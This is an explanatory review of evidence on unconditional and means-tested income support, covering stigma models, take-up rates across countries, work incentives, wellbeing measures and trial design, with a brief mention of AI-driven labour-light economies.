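# Unconditional Income: Evidence on Stigma, Take-Up, Work, Wellbeing and Political Durability

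## What unconditional income is, and how its effects are measured

Unconditional income is money that a government, charity or other body pays regularly, without requiring recipients to work or look for work or restricting how they spend it. Some payments go to everyone in a place, such as the yearly dividend Alaska sends its residents from its oil revenues. Others go only to people on low incomes, as in many recent American experiments.

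The proposal is old and has gone by many names, among them demogrant, state bonus and negative income tax. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) names supporters as different as Charles Murray, a political scientist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, and Andy Stern, a former trade union president. Some supporters want to replace existing welfare programmes, some want to add to them, and some have in mind a future in which machines do much of the work. All of them have to consider whether the way a government hands out money affects who gets it, how recipients feel, how much they work and whether the programme lasts.

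### Conditions and means tests

Conditions and means tests are separate features of a payment, though people often confuse them, and a programme can have one without the other. A condition requires claimants to do something, such as take a job or send a child to school. A means test limits the payment to people whose income or savings fall below a set level.

| | Means-tested | Universal |
|---|---|---|
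| **Conditional** | Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (US cash welfare, with work requirements); Earned Income Tax Credit (US, for people with earnings) | "Participation income" (a proposal: money for anyone who works, studies, cares for relatives or volunteers) |
| **Unconditional** | Canada Child Benefit; China's Dibao; US guaranteed-income pilots with an income limit | Alaska's dividend; the Eastern Cherokee tribe's payments to its adult members from casino revenues |

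Real programmes do not always fit in one cell. After the 2017 tax reform, the US Child Tax Credit began to shrink only at an income of $200,000, or $400,000 for a married couple, so it was close to universal among families with children, but a parent with no earnings got nothing. China's Dibao tops up poor households' incomes to a local threshold. Ko and Moffitt (2022), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, call it essentially unconditional, though local officials have considerable discretion over who receives it.

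The word "universal" is also used loosely. Some writers apply it to any payment that depends only on age, such as a grant for every newborn, while the World Bank's 2020 overview, *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, reserves it for payments to everyone in a society. The looser usage is more useful for comparing programmes, because a benefit for all children has no means test, so no parent has to prove poverty. The overview also adds a third dimension, whether help comes as cash, vouchers or goods. Food stamps, which buy only food, don't count as unconditional income by that test.

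A basic income is unconditional and universal. The Belgian philosopher Van Parijs, a leading advocate of the idea, adds in *Basic Income* (2000) that it is paid to individuals, not households. Existing minimum-income schemes usually pay a couple less than two single people, so officials have to check who lives with whom. Van Parijs sets no minimum amount, so Alaska already had a basic income by his definition. Hoynes and Rothstein require the payment to be enough to live on, which no rich country has ever tried, even in a pilot.

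American cities and charities have tried guaranteed income, which is regular unconditional money for a selected group. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 such pilots that began between 2017 and 2025, with about 41,000 recipients. The average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half. *Recent Guaranteed-Income Pilots Offer Lessons for Program Design and Implementation* (Rodriguez, Kagawa and colleagues) found that just over half of the programmes with published rules set an income limit, while others chose people by neighbourhood, pregnancy or a recent release from prison.

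Hoynes and Rothstein fit nearly all cash programmes into one formula, where Y is a family's earnings:

Benefit = E × min( G + S×Y, M, max( M − T×(Y − P), 0 ) )

E is 1 for families in an eligible group and 0 for everyone else. G is the guarantee, the amount paid to a family with no earnings. S is the rate at which the benefit grows as earnings rise, and M is the maximum benefit. P is the level of earnings at which the benefit starts to fall, and T is the withdrawal rate, the benefit lost for each extra dollar earned. Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main US cash welfare programme until 1996, had a low G (about $600 a month for a family of three in the median state, in 2017 dollars) and a T of 100% for most of its history. The Earned Income Tax Credit has a G of zero and, for a parent of two in 2017, an S of 40%. A pure basic income has a high G, a T of zero and an E of 1 for everybody.

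### One income by two routes

Suppose the government guarantees people $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn. Someone who earns $10,000 loses $5,000 of the guarantee, keeps $7,000 and ends the year with $17,000. If the government instead gives everyone $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 50%, the same person receives the full $12,000, pays $5,000 in tax and also ends the year with $17,000.

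The two schemes give identical incomes up to earnings of $24,000. At that point the means-tested benefit has been fully withdrawn, and the tax bill under the universal scheme equals the grant. Above $24,000 the incomes differ, unless the means-tested scheme also taxes earnings above that level at 50%, which makes it a negative income tax. The example below applies each scheme to a country of four people.

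| Earnings | Universal grant | Tax | Negative income tax: benefit | Tax | Final income, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $0 | $17,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $24,000 |
| $62,000 | $12,000 | $31,000 | $0 | $19,000 | $43,000 |
| **Total** | **$48,000** | **$48,000** | **$19,000** | **$19,000** | **$96,000** |

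Everyone ends up with the same income under both schemes, but the universal payment needs a budget of $48,000 and the negative income tax needs $19,000. In *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, Chang, Han and Kim (2024) prove that the two schemes produce the same final incomes for any income distribution, provided that the tax is flat, the withdrawal rate equals the tax rate and the budget balances. In their model of the US economy, a universal payment of 20% of average income costs 15.4% of GDP, and the equivalent negative income tax costs 3.8%. In *The Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income*, Harvey estimated that ending official poverty in the United States in 2002 would have required $1.69 trillion in extra spending with a universal payment and $826 billion with a negative income tax.

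This is why published costs differ so much. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that giving every US adult $12,000 would cost about $3 trillion a year, three quarters of all federal spending in 2017. *The Cost of Basic Income* (2024) puts the gross cost of its scheme at $3.415 trillion and the net cost at 15.7% of that, about $536 billion, by leaving out the money that people would pay in tax and get back. The net figure is the better guide to how much money moves from richer to poorer households, but it mostly leaves out the output lost because of the tax rate. In the simulation by Chang and colleagues, the 20% tax lowers long-run output by 12% compared with an economy that has no taxes or transfers, whatever the scheme is called.

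The economist Gregory Mankiw, whom Chang and colleagues quote, concluded that "the difference is only a matter of framing." As arithmetic that is right, provided everyone who is owed a benefit receives it. If the person earning $10,000 never claims the income-tested guarantee, she lives on $10,000 instead of $17,000. Under the universal scheme she doesn't have to claim on grounds of poverty, and her neighbours learn nothing about her from her getting the money. Van Parijs makes both points and adds that a basic income arrives before anyone has assessed the recipient's income, whereas a negative income tax normally arrives afterwards. Somebody who loses a job in spring may therefore wait for the money, and somebody who takes a risky job may fear a gap in payments if it falls through. He concedes that the difference shrinks if the authorities collect tax every payday or pay the credit in advance,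 and that a country with a corrupt tax office may do better not to send money back and forth.

How the budget looks may also matter a good deal to voters. Hoynes and Rothstein think it could help a universal scheme, since even well-off taxpayers can see themselves as beneficiaries. But headlines about a $3 trillion budget could just as easily defeat one.

### Who claims, and how much they work

The take-up rate is the share of people eligible for a benefit who receive it. If 100 households qualify and 60 get the money, take-up is 60%. The number of eligible households is hard to estimate. Researchers usually rely on household surveys, which Ko and Moffitt explain are bad at capturing eligibility rules such as income deductions and savings limits, and circumstances that change from month to month. Suppose 20 of those 100 households have too much in savings to qualify, and none of them receives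 the benefit. True take-up is then 60 out of 80, or 75%. Work requirements raise a harder problem, because a person who fails one might count as ineligible or as an eligible person whom the paperwork kept out. Ko and Moffitt note that most estimates ignore such rules. Eligibility is much easier to count for a universal payment, but take-up can still be incomplete because people need to register and have some way to receive the money.

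Economists separate two effects of unconditional income on work. Suppose a woman earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, $800 in all, and starts receiving another $200 a week, which she keeps whatever she earns. An extra hour of work still brings in $20. If she cuts back to 37 hours because she can now afford to, that is the income effect, a change in work that comes from having more money when the pay for another hour is unchanged.

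If the $200 is replaced by a guarantee of $500 a week that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar she earns, she still gets $100 at 40 hours. That leaves her better off than with no benefit, so there is still an income effect. But an hour off now costs her only $10, because the benefit makes up the other half of the lost wage. Any change in her hours caused by this lower reward for work is the substitution effect.

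The usual argument for universal grants over means-tested ones is that a payment nobody withdraws has no substitution effect. This holds for the grant alone, but not once the tax that funds it is included. With a 50% tax, a worker earning $20 an hour keeps $10 from each extra hour, the same as under a means-tested grant that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned. In most trials a charity or a city provides the money and participants face no new tax, so the trials measure something close to a pure income effect.

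That effect is usually expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in work for each 1% change in income. Hoynes and Rothstein use values between −0.05 and −0.10 from earlier research. A $12,000 grant would raise the average income of single-adult families by 33%, so they expect hours to fall by between 1.6% and 3.3%. They warn that people might respond differently to a sum large enough to live on. Extra cash can also increase work if it pays for childcare or a car repair that someone needs to take a job.

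### Scoring how people feel

Most studies measure wellbeing with short questionnaires. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 index has five statements about the past two weeks, including one about feeling cheerful and in good spirits. Respondents rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Researchers add the ratings and multiply by 4 to get a score from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean better wellbeing. Clinicians often check for depression when the score is 50 or less. The Perceived Stress Scale has ten questions about the past month, each scored from 0 to 4. Higher totals mean more stress, and a total near 40 means severe stress. Studies usually measure life satisfaction with a single question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

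To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose people without the payment average 55 on the WHO-5, with an SD of 20, and people with it average 59. The effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 SD. By convention, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves the typical recipient from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of the comparison group, and 0.5 SD moves her to about the 69th. A larger effect in SDs does not always mean a larger improvement, because the same four points would be 0.4 SD in a group with an SD of 10.

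All these scores rely on self-reports, and recipients know that they are getting money. The timing of the survey also matters. *Does Income Affect Health* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a marked fall in stress in a large US trial, but the fall did not last beyond the first year, so a twelve-month pilot would have given a more positive result.

### Randomisation and attrition

People who sign up for a cash programme may differ from those who do not, and their lives would have changed even without the money. Researchers deal with both problems by randomly choosing which applicants get the payment, so that those who get it and those who do not start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Later differences between the two groups then come from the payment or from chance, and differences due to chance tend to be smaller when the groups are larger.

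Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) ran the trial behind the stress result, described in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They enrolled 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois and gave each of them $50 a month. Months later they chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while the other 2,000 stayed on $50 as the control group. Wages for low-paid Americans rose quickly in that period, so a before-and-after comparison would have credited the cash with gains that the control group also made.

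Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can bias the comparison between recipients and the control group. For example, a study might have 100 people in each group, with half of each group working at the end. If 20 of the working recipients are too busy to answer the last survey, the researchers will count 30 workers among the remaining 80 recipients, or 37.5%, against 50% in the control group. The payment will seem to have cut employment by 12.5 percentage points even though it had no effect. The bias is smaller when the same kinds of people drop out of both groups, but researchers can rarely be sure that they do.

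Vivalt and colleagues waited to draw the 1,000 recipients partly so that early dropouts would leave before the draw. Their final survey reached 96% of participants, and they checked employment against official earnings records. They also recalculated their results after trimming the group that had answered more often, to see how much the missing people could have changed the findings. Few pilots come close to a 96% response rate. Corinth and Mayhew found average attrition of 37% among the randomised US pilots that reported it or published enough data to calculate it. A Los Angeles pilot with 3,202 recipients lost 55% of its sample.

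The conclusion can depend on which studies are included. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns for cash payments, combines randomised trials, studies with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Corinth and Mayhew, who work at the American Enterprise Institute, used only randomised trials and found a small average fall in employment across the four largest. Both organisations have a view on welfare policy, but Corinth and Mayhew's result deserves more weight because it comes from large trials with comparison groups.

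Even a flawless trial cannot show what a permanent national scheme would do to prices or whether voters would keep it, because trials are temporary, cover a small part of the population and do not raise anyone's taxes. Evidence on those questions must come from benefit records, places that paid every resident and the history of programmes.

People now also use this evidence to guess how income support would work in a labour-light economy, a hypothetical one in which machines do most production and wages are no longer most people's main income. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, argued in 2016 for pilots with something like that future in mind, and later helped to fund the trial in Texas and Illinois. A fall in working hours would mean something different in such an economy. Hoynes and Rothstein point out that if jobs are disappearing, one might even hope that a basic income leads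 people to work less.

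## Economic models of why people claim or do not claim

In the simplest economic model of work and welfare, nobody turns down a benefit they qualify for, because people weigh money against free time and the benefit gives them more money without taking any time. Kurita (2019), in *Essays on Economic Models of Welfare Stigma*, points out that this model can explain why someone who could work lives on a benefit instead, but not why a poor person who qualifies never applies. Ko and Moffitt compare not applying to leaving a dollar bill on the sidewalk.

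Economists have explained why some eligible people don't claim benefits by adding the burdens of claiming to their models. Some burdens are practical, such as filling in forms and finding out the rules. Another is stigma, which covers claimants' own shame, the contempt they expect from others, and the low opinion others actually have of them.

### Moffitt's stigma cost

Robert Moffitt, co-author of that review, put stigma into a formal economic model in 1983. In his model a person's utility, the economist's term for how well off she feels, is

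Utility = U(Y + γPB) − φP

Y is her income without the benefit and B is the benefit. P is 1 if she claims and 0 if she does not. U turns money into wellbeing. φ is the stigma of being on welfare at all, which is the same for a benefit of $20 or $500. γ is how much a dollar of welfare is worth to her compared with a dollar of other income. If γ is 0.7, a dollar of welfare feels like 70 cents, so this part of the stigma grows with the benefit.

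With only the flat cost, she claims when U(Y + B) − U(Y) is greater than φ. Currie (2004), in *The Take Up of Social Benefits*, notes that other costs fit easily into the same formula. People then claim when the benefit is worth more to them than the hassle and stigma combined, so those who qualify for small sums should be the least likely to claim. Wu found this pattern when the US food stamp programme raised its income limit. Many households became eligible for low benefits, but few of them enrolled.

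A variable cost alone never stops anyone from claiming, because a benefit dollar valued at 70 cents is still better than nothing, but it does affect work. The worker in the earlier example earns $20 an hour and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns. An extra hour of work reduces her benefit by $10, which she values at only $7. The hour is therworth $13 to her, rather than the $10 she would gain if she valued benefits at their full amount, so she has more reason to work.

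Moffitt had no data on shame, so he inferred it from behaviour. Using 565 households headed by women from the 1976 wave of a long-running American survey, he estimated how much each would gain from Aid to Families with Dependent Children. He included women who earned too much to qualify, since they could have qualified by working less. He treated stigma as the cost needed to explain why women who would have gained stayed off the programme. He found a clear flat cost, which was higher for older women, for smaller families and where unemployment was low. He also tested for a variable cost, which would make a welfare dollar worth less than an earned one. His estimate of γ, the relative value of a welfare dollar, was 1.42, so he concluded that the variable cost did not matter.

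In this method, φ includes the effect of every obstacle the model leaves out, so it would count a woman as ashamed if she didn't claim because she had never heard of the programme. Celhay (2025) makes this objection in *Stigma in Welfare Programs* and instead looks for stigma among people who receive benefits but don't admit it in surveys. Currie concluded in her review that practical obstacles probably matter a good deal more than stigma. When food stamps moved from paper coupons to a debit card, which other shoppers were less likely to notice, take-up did not measurably change.

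Manchester and Mumford (2008), in *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?*, estimated that the psychological cost of claiming welfare is much larger than the time cost. They studied single mothers who could claim food stamps, another food programme called WIC, or both. They assumed that a woman bears the psychological cost once, however many programmes she joins, while the time cost adds up with each one. On that assumption, food stamps took 0.81 hours a week and WIC 1.31, worth about $9.25 at claimants' wages, while the psychological cost came to about $215 a week. Some of the $215 may well reflect confusion rather than stigma, because people also have to learn how a welfare office works only once, and the model assumes that every mother knows about both programmes.

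It may not be possible to separate stigma completely from the burden of applying. Currie gives the example of a 30-page form full of personal and seemingly irrelevant questions, which wastes applicants' time and may also humiliate them. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky Fink et al., 2026) suggests that a fuller account of stigma could explain why cutting paperwork has not closed the gap between those who qualify and those who claim.

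### Where stigma comes from

Moffitt took each person's stigma as given. Besley and Coate (1992), in *Understanding Welfare Stigma*, proposed two sources for it. In their model, taxpayers finance a benefit for poor people. Some poor people cannot work, and the rest can but dislike it to different degrees. Officials cannot tell who is able to work. A poor person who can work claims if the benefit minus the stigma is worth more to her than the wage minus her dislike of working.

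One source of stigma is statistical discrimination. Other people do not know why a particular person is claiming, so they assume she has the traits of the average claimant. Among people who can work, those who dislike it most are the ones who claim, and this hurts the reputation of everyone on the benefit, including people too ill to work. Stigma depends on how much more the average claimant dislikes work than the average poor person. The table below covers 100 poor people, 50 of whom cannot work. Dislike of work is spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50, both among those who can work and among those who cannot.

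| Able people who claim | Their average dislike of work | Average for all claimants | Gap that causes stigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 95 | 54 | 4 |
| 20 of 50 | 80 | 59 | 9 |
| 35 of 50 | 65 | 56 | 6 |
| 50 of 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A more generous benefit attracts more claimants who are able to work, which at first widens the gap. But each new group minds work less than the one before, and in this example the gap starts to shrink once about 21 of the 50 are claiming. Besley and Coate therefore find that a higher benefit can raise or lower this kind of stigma.

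The other source of stigma is taxpayer resentment. Each taxpayer cares about poverty to some degree and has a benefit level she thinks is right. If the actual benefit is higher, she resents the people who get it, and stigma is the sum of this resentment across taxpayers. In this model, a higher benefit always means more stigma. If taxpayers become richer, resentment falls, but statistical stigma stays the same.

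The effect of wider eligibility on stigma depends on how it happens. If officials check less carefully and let through more people who are able to work, stigma rises under both views. Besley and Coate conclude that better targeting reduces stigma, and suggest that making claimants work for the benefit could eliminate the statistical kind. They accept that closer checks cost taxpayers money and may also hurt claimants' feelings.

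This is awkward for supporters of universal payments, but they can point to the last row of the table. If everyone receives the money, nobody can infer anything about a person's character from the fact that they receive it. The resentment view is less encouraging, because more recipients mean higher taxes. But a universal payment makes every taxpayer a recipient, and the model doesn't include people who are both.

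Besley and Coate also assume that people who cannot work always claim, since they would otherwise have nothing to live on. This rules out the most worrying kind of non-claiming. Kurita instead lets these people differ in how much stigma hurts them, and finds that the same rules can lead to two outcomes. In one, stigma is high, many people who cannot work do not claim, and few able people claim. In the other, stigma is low and more of both groups claim. A higher benefit can even reduce claiming by people who cannot work, because it attracts able claimants who damage the reputation of all claimants.

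### Norms, and two stable take-up rates

Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, model people who choose whether to work or live on public money, and who also vote on how much public money there should be. They assume a norm that people should live off their own work. Each person feels this norm more strongly when more people follow it, so when more people stop working, it becomes easier for others to stop.

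In an earlier version from 1996, Lindbeck and colleagues show that a gradual change in outside conditions can cause a sudden jump in behaviour. In a 2002 follow-up, they let the norm adjust with a delay, so a temporary change in unemployment can have a lasting effect on the number of people on benefits. In that model, voters also choose less generous benefits than they would if the norm were fixed.

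This norm is against living without work, so a person who quits her job to live on a universal payment breaks it, while an employed person who receives the payment does not. A universal payment could therefore end the stigma of claiming without changing the stigma of not working.

An example shows how the same group of people can settle at two very different take-up rates. A benefit pays $100 a month. Stigma, expressed in money, is $80 × (1 − share claiming), so it falls to zero when everyone claims. One fifth of people have a hassle cost of $10 a month, and the rest have one of $60.

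| Share claiming | Stigma | Net gain with $10 hassle | Net gain with $60 hassle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $64 | $26 | −$24 |
| 40% | $48 | $42 | −$8 |
| 50% | $40 | $50 | $0 |
| 60% | $32 | $58 | $8 |
| 100% | $0 | $90 | $40 |

People who face little hassle always claim. When they are the only claimants, everyone else would lose $24 each by claiming, so take-up stays at 20%. When everyone claims, even people who face a lot of hassle gain $40 each, so nobody leaves and take-up stays at 100%. If a campaign raised take-up to 40%, the new claimants would be $8 worse off and would drop out. If it raised take-up to 60%, the remaining people would gain by claiming, and take-up would climb to 100%.

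If take-up starts at 20%, cutting the larger hassle cost from $60 to $40 would change nothing, since $64 of stigma plus $40 of hassle is still more than $100. Cutting it to $35 would bring everyone in, and they would all stay even if the hassle cost went back to $60. The example also suggests caution about estimates like Moffitt's. The same people face $64 of stigma at 20% take-up and none at full take-up, so a measured stigma cost may not carry over to a programme that everyone uses.

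Other claimants can also help by explaining how to apply, and the evidence is mixed on whether this information or lower stigma matters more. Currie describes her study with Anna Aizer of publicly funded prenatal care in California, which found that women's use of the programme closely followed that of others in their ethnic group and area. The link was at least as strong among women who had used the programme before and so already knew about it. Anders and Rafkin, in *The Welfare Effects of Eligibility Expansions*, find that wider eligibility for food stamps raised enrolment among people who already qualified, but their evidence points to better information rather than lower stigma as the reason.

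### Burdens as a filter

Some economists think making benefits hard to claim can be useful. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) considers a government that wants to help people with low earning power but can observe only what people earn. So someone with high earning power can work less and pass as poor.

In their example, one worker has a wage of 2 and another has a wage of 1. The government taxes the high-wage worker to fund a transfer to anyone who earns less than a limit. If the limit is what the low-wage worker would choose to earn anyway, a transfer above 1.25 would lead the high-wage worker to earn less in order to qualify. If the government lowers the limit to 3.6, below the roughly 4.2 that the low-wage worker would like to earn, qualifying becomes much less attractive to the high-wage worker. The transfer can then rise to 1.575,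 which leaves the low-wage worker better off despite the restriction.

Nichols and Zeckhauser extend this to "ordeals", requirements that serve no purpose except to put people off. Suppose a transfer would give one person 100 units of wellbeing and another only 10. A requirement that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units keeps the second person out, while the first still gains 89. They suggest that tedious procedures and demeaning tests may sort applicants in this way.

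The ordeal also hurts everyone who goes through it. With these numbers, and assuming the money saved is worth as much to the needier people as their first transfer, the ordeal helps overall only if more than about 11% of those eligible are the less needy kind. If 5 people in 100 are, the other 95 lose a total of 1,045 units, while the five transfers saved are worth at most 500 in total. Unrath studied the removal of a quarterly report that food stamp recipients had to file. The change did most to keep enrolled the households he had predicted were least likely to struggle for food, but he still concluded that ending the report did more good than harm.

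An application requirement can also screen out the needier person. If she has no car and reads poorly, the burden might be 110 units for her and 5 for the other person, so only the less needy person claims. Ko and Moffitt conclude that the result depends on how need, costs and information are related. Currie thinks the burden may well be highest for the people in greatest need. She adds that a parent or carer often has to apply while a child or sick relative gets the benefit, so the person deciding may give up too soon. An hour in a queue costs a richer applicant more in lost pay, but it may reduce a poor applicant's wellbeing more, according to *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*.

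Behavioural economics gives further reasons for doubt. Claiming takes effort now and brings money later, and many people give extra weight to the present. Someone who counts anything in the future at half its value would see a $60 hassle today for $100 next month as a $10 loss. She would see the same hassle next week as a $20 gain, because she halves both amounts. She decides to apply next week, and next week she decides the same again. Ko and Moffitt also mention the hypothesis that people on low incomes face cognitive barriers to weighing up a benefit. If so, complicated rules would deter some of the people the benefit is for.

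Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer program complexity and the take-up of social benefits*, treat complexity as a by-product of checking who qualifies. Stricter checks can make officials' decisions more accurate, but they also make applying harder, so some eligible people never apply. In their model, even the best possible programme is often very complex and misses some eligible people, so low take-up does not prove that a programme is badly designed. In a 2008 version of the paper, Kleven and Kopczuk find that the size of the benefit generally screens people better than complexity or eligibility rules do, so it can make sense for the government to pay more than the minimum it wants people to have.

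Stigma could act as a filter in the same way if it mostly put off people who could easily work. But in Manchester and Mumford's estimates, the women with the strongest taste for leisure tended to find claiming the least psychologically burdensome.

### Predictions for a universal payment

If a flat stigma cost keeps people from claiming, take-up of a means-tested benefit should rise with the amount, while nearly everyone should take up even a small universal payment. High take-up of an automatic payment cannot show that stigma was the obstacle, because automatic payment removes the forms as well as the shame. A universal payment that people have to apply for is a better test, since almost everyone will apply if shame is the main obstacle. If Currie is right about practical obstacles, many will not apply, and an automatic means-tested benefit could reach more of its target group than a universal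 one with a long form.

Models in which stigma depends on the number of claimants predict that take-up will barely respond to improvements until one is large enough, then rise sharply and stay high after the improvement ends. These models also imply that paying a few hundred people scattered across a city will have a different effect from paying all their neighbours too. Most American pilots do only the first, so they cannot test these models. If work norms adjust slowly, a permanent payment might reduce work more in its tenth year than in its second.

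The two accounts of stigma also imply different attitudes towards recipients. If stigma comes from statistical discrimination, people should think no worse of someone for receiving a payment that everyone gets. If it comes from taxpayer resentment, hostility should rise with the tax bill and probably fall on people who receive much more than they pay in tax.

Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument depends on who starts claiming when it gets easier. If the new claimants need the money less than the existing ones, the old burdens were helping to target it, and a universal payment has to recover through taxes what it gives to people who don't need it. If they are needier, the burdens were making the targeting worse.

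## Benefit records: how many eligible people claim

In rich countries, take-up of means-tested benefits ranges from about 20% to almost 100%. Ko and Moffitt collected estimates from 28 countries and found that many were close to 50%, while a fairly large group were between 32% and 37%. Low take-up is as common in Europe as in the United States, despite Europe's reputation for more inclusive welfare.

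### Current take-up rates

More recent estimates come from government departments and from a chapter that Frey and Hyee wrote for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, the Food and Nutrition Service runs the food stamp programme, now called the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). It reports that 88% of eligible people received SNAP in fiscal year 2022. Britain's Pension Credit, which raises poor pensioners' incomes to a guaranteed minimum, does worse. Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025) gives a rate of 62% for 2023–24, down from 65% a year earlier. Universal payments can also miss people. In Bolivia every older person is entitled to a state pension, but about 20% do not register for it, according to Tres Vilanova (2024), in *Why Do Eligible Individuals Fail to Enrol in Government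 Social Benefits?*

Few governments publish take-up rates regularly, so some of the figures below are more than ten years old.

| Programme | Means test | Year | Take-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cash welfare | Yes | 2012 | 28% | Ko and Moffitt |
| US food stamps (SNAP) | Yes | 2022 | 88% | Food and Nutrition Service |
| US Earned Income Tax Credit | Yes | 2011–17 | About 80% | Frey and Hyee |
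| UK Pension Credit | Yes | 2023–24 | 62% | Credit Connect |
| French minimum income (RSA) | Yes | 2018 | 66% | Ko and Moffitt |
| Belgian working-age social assistance | Yes | Published 2022 | 49–63% | Frey and Hyee |
| Austrian minimum income | Yes | 2015 | 70% | Ko and Moffitt |
| Canada Child Benefit | Yes | 2015–17 | 89% | Ko and Moffitt |
| UK Child Benefit | No, but high earners repay it | 2016–17 | 93% | Frey and Hyee |
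| Bolivian state pension | No | Published 2022 | About 80% | Tres Vilanova |

In 1995, 82% of eligible American families received cash welfare through Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Congress replaced the program in 1996 with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which brought in work requirements, time limits and lower benefits, and by 2012 take-up had fallen to 28%. Ko and Moffitt say that researchers have not established how much each change contributed. Frey and Hyee report that 21 of every 100 American families in poverty received TANF in 2020. Many families below the poverty line earn too much to qualify, so this figure is not a take-up rate, but it does not suggest that take-up has recovered.

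Falk, whose work Ko and Moffitt review, found that a growing share of the families who went without TANF had no job, no earnings and an income far below the poverty line. The new rules were supposed to move people off welfare if they could work, but they seem to have kept out many of the poorest families.

In 2022, SNAP served nearly all eligible households below the poverty line and about half of those above it. Households above the line usually qualify for smaller amounts, so this pattern is what we would expect if the burden of claiming were the same whatever the payment. However, 2022 was an unusual year because pandemic emergency rules had raised many households' payments and relaxed some of the paperwork.

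Nearly a million pensioner families miss out on an average of £2,600 a year in Pension Credit, according to a consultant quoted in IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*. Pensioners who miss out on the credit often miss other help too, such as a council tax discount and a free television licence for people over 75, according to Age UK's *1.1 million women pensioners live in poverty*.

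The government has advertised Pension Credit on television, on the radio and in doctors' surgeries since April 2022, yet the take-up rate was lower in 2023–24 than the year before. Applications rose after July 2024, when ministers announced that they would restrict the Winter Fuel Payment to pensioners on Pension Credit or certain other benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2025) reports 320,300 applications in the year after the announcement, 44% more than in the previous year. The department has since released take-up estimates for 2024–25, which a minister cited in a written answer (UK Parliament, *Pensioners*, 2026).

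Universal Credit has replaced most means-tested benefits for British people of working age, but DWP's *Income-related benefits* states that the department cannot currently estimate a take-up rate for it. Statisticians are still working out how to count people who are entitled to Universal Credit, or to the benefits it is replacing, and receive neither. In 2014–15, take-up of the older benefits was 50% for the main benefit for jobseekers, 65% for the tax credit for low-paid workers and 76% for help with rent.

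Ghelani and Hession (2025), in *Missing Out 2025*, estimate that people in Great Britain will leave £24.1 billion of benefits and bill discounts unclaimed in 2025–26, with Universal Credit among the largest amounts. Calculating a take-up rate from this total would also require the amount people do claim. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* gives a much lower figure, £3.7 billion, but it covers only people who already receive benefits and would get more if the department had accurate details about them.

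### Automatic payments and claims

The way a benefit is delivered seems to affect take-up at least as much as the means test does. Ko and Moffitt found that take-up was typically high where the tax authority ran the benefit, or where the government already held records on most of the population. Many of the lowest rates were in programmes where local offices take applications and periodically recheck them. Ko and Moffitt suggest that administrative barriers are probably responsible, and that local programmes may also carry more stigma than tax credits.

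The Canada Child Benefit shrinks as family income rises, but parents get it through the tax system, and about nine in ten eligible families receive it. On First Nations reserves, the rate is between 77% and 82%. In the United States, most people who miss out on the Earned Income Tax Credit do so because they don't file a tax return. Australia runs all its benefits through one agency, and the estimated take-up of its means-tested Disability Support Pension was 98%.

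Spain allows a closer comparison because it has two means-tested payments for older people on low incomes. One is a supplement for people with small pensions. The pension agency checks who qualifies and may invite them to apply, and between 76% and 80% of those eligible received the supplement in 2004. The other is a pension for people who did not pay enough contributions. They have to claim it themselves, and take-up was between 35% and 60%. The agency's check probably accounts for much of the difference, but people who already draw a pension are also easier to reach and may feel that they have earned the supplement.

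An automatic payment can miss people who have not claimed the benefit that triggers it. Scotland pays its Child Winter Heating Payment automatically to children who receive certain disability benefits, so the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives no take-up rate for it. A disabled child whose parents have never claimed one of these benefits does not get the heating payment.

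The previous section suggested that a universal payment with an application form would be a good test of whether stigma is the main obstacle to claiming. UK Child Benefit comes close, since parents have to claim it and almost all of them could. Take-up was 96% in 2014–15. Parents are unlikely to be ashamed of claiming money that nearly every other parent claims, so the few who did not claim probably had other reasons. Bolivia's pension suggests that in a poorer country registration alone can stop a fifth of people from claiming. People also have to claim the British state pension, but DWP's take-up statistics don't include it because they cover only means-tested help for pensioners.

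The gap of more than 30 percentage points between Child Benefit and Pension Credit does not measure the effect of stigma, because the two benefits also differ in other ways. Pension Credit claimants have to answer many more questions, including about savings, housing costs and other income. New parents also have to deal with midwives and registrars when they become eligible, whereas a pensioner may fall below the income limit without noticing.

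### How reliable the rates are

Researchers can miscount both eligible people and recipients. Eligibility is hard to measure partly because a programme may assess income over six months, or recheck it only once a year, while a survey asks about a different period. In France, 34% of households eligible for the minimum income do not receive it in a given quarter, but only about 20% go without it for three quarters in a row. A good part of French non-take-up is therefore temporary, and may include people whose income has only just fallen.

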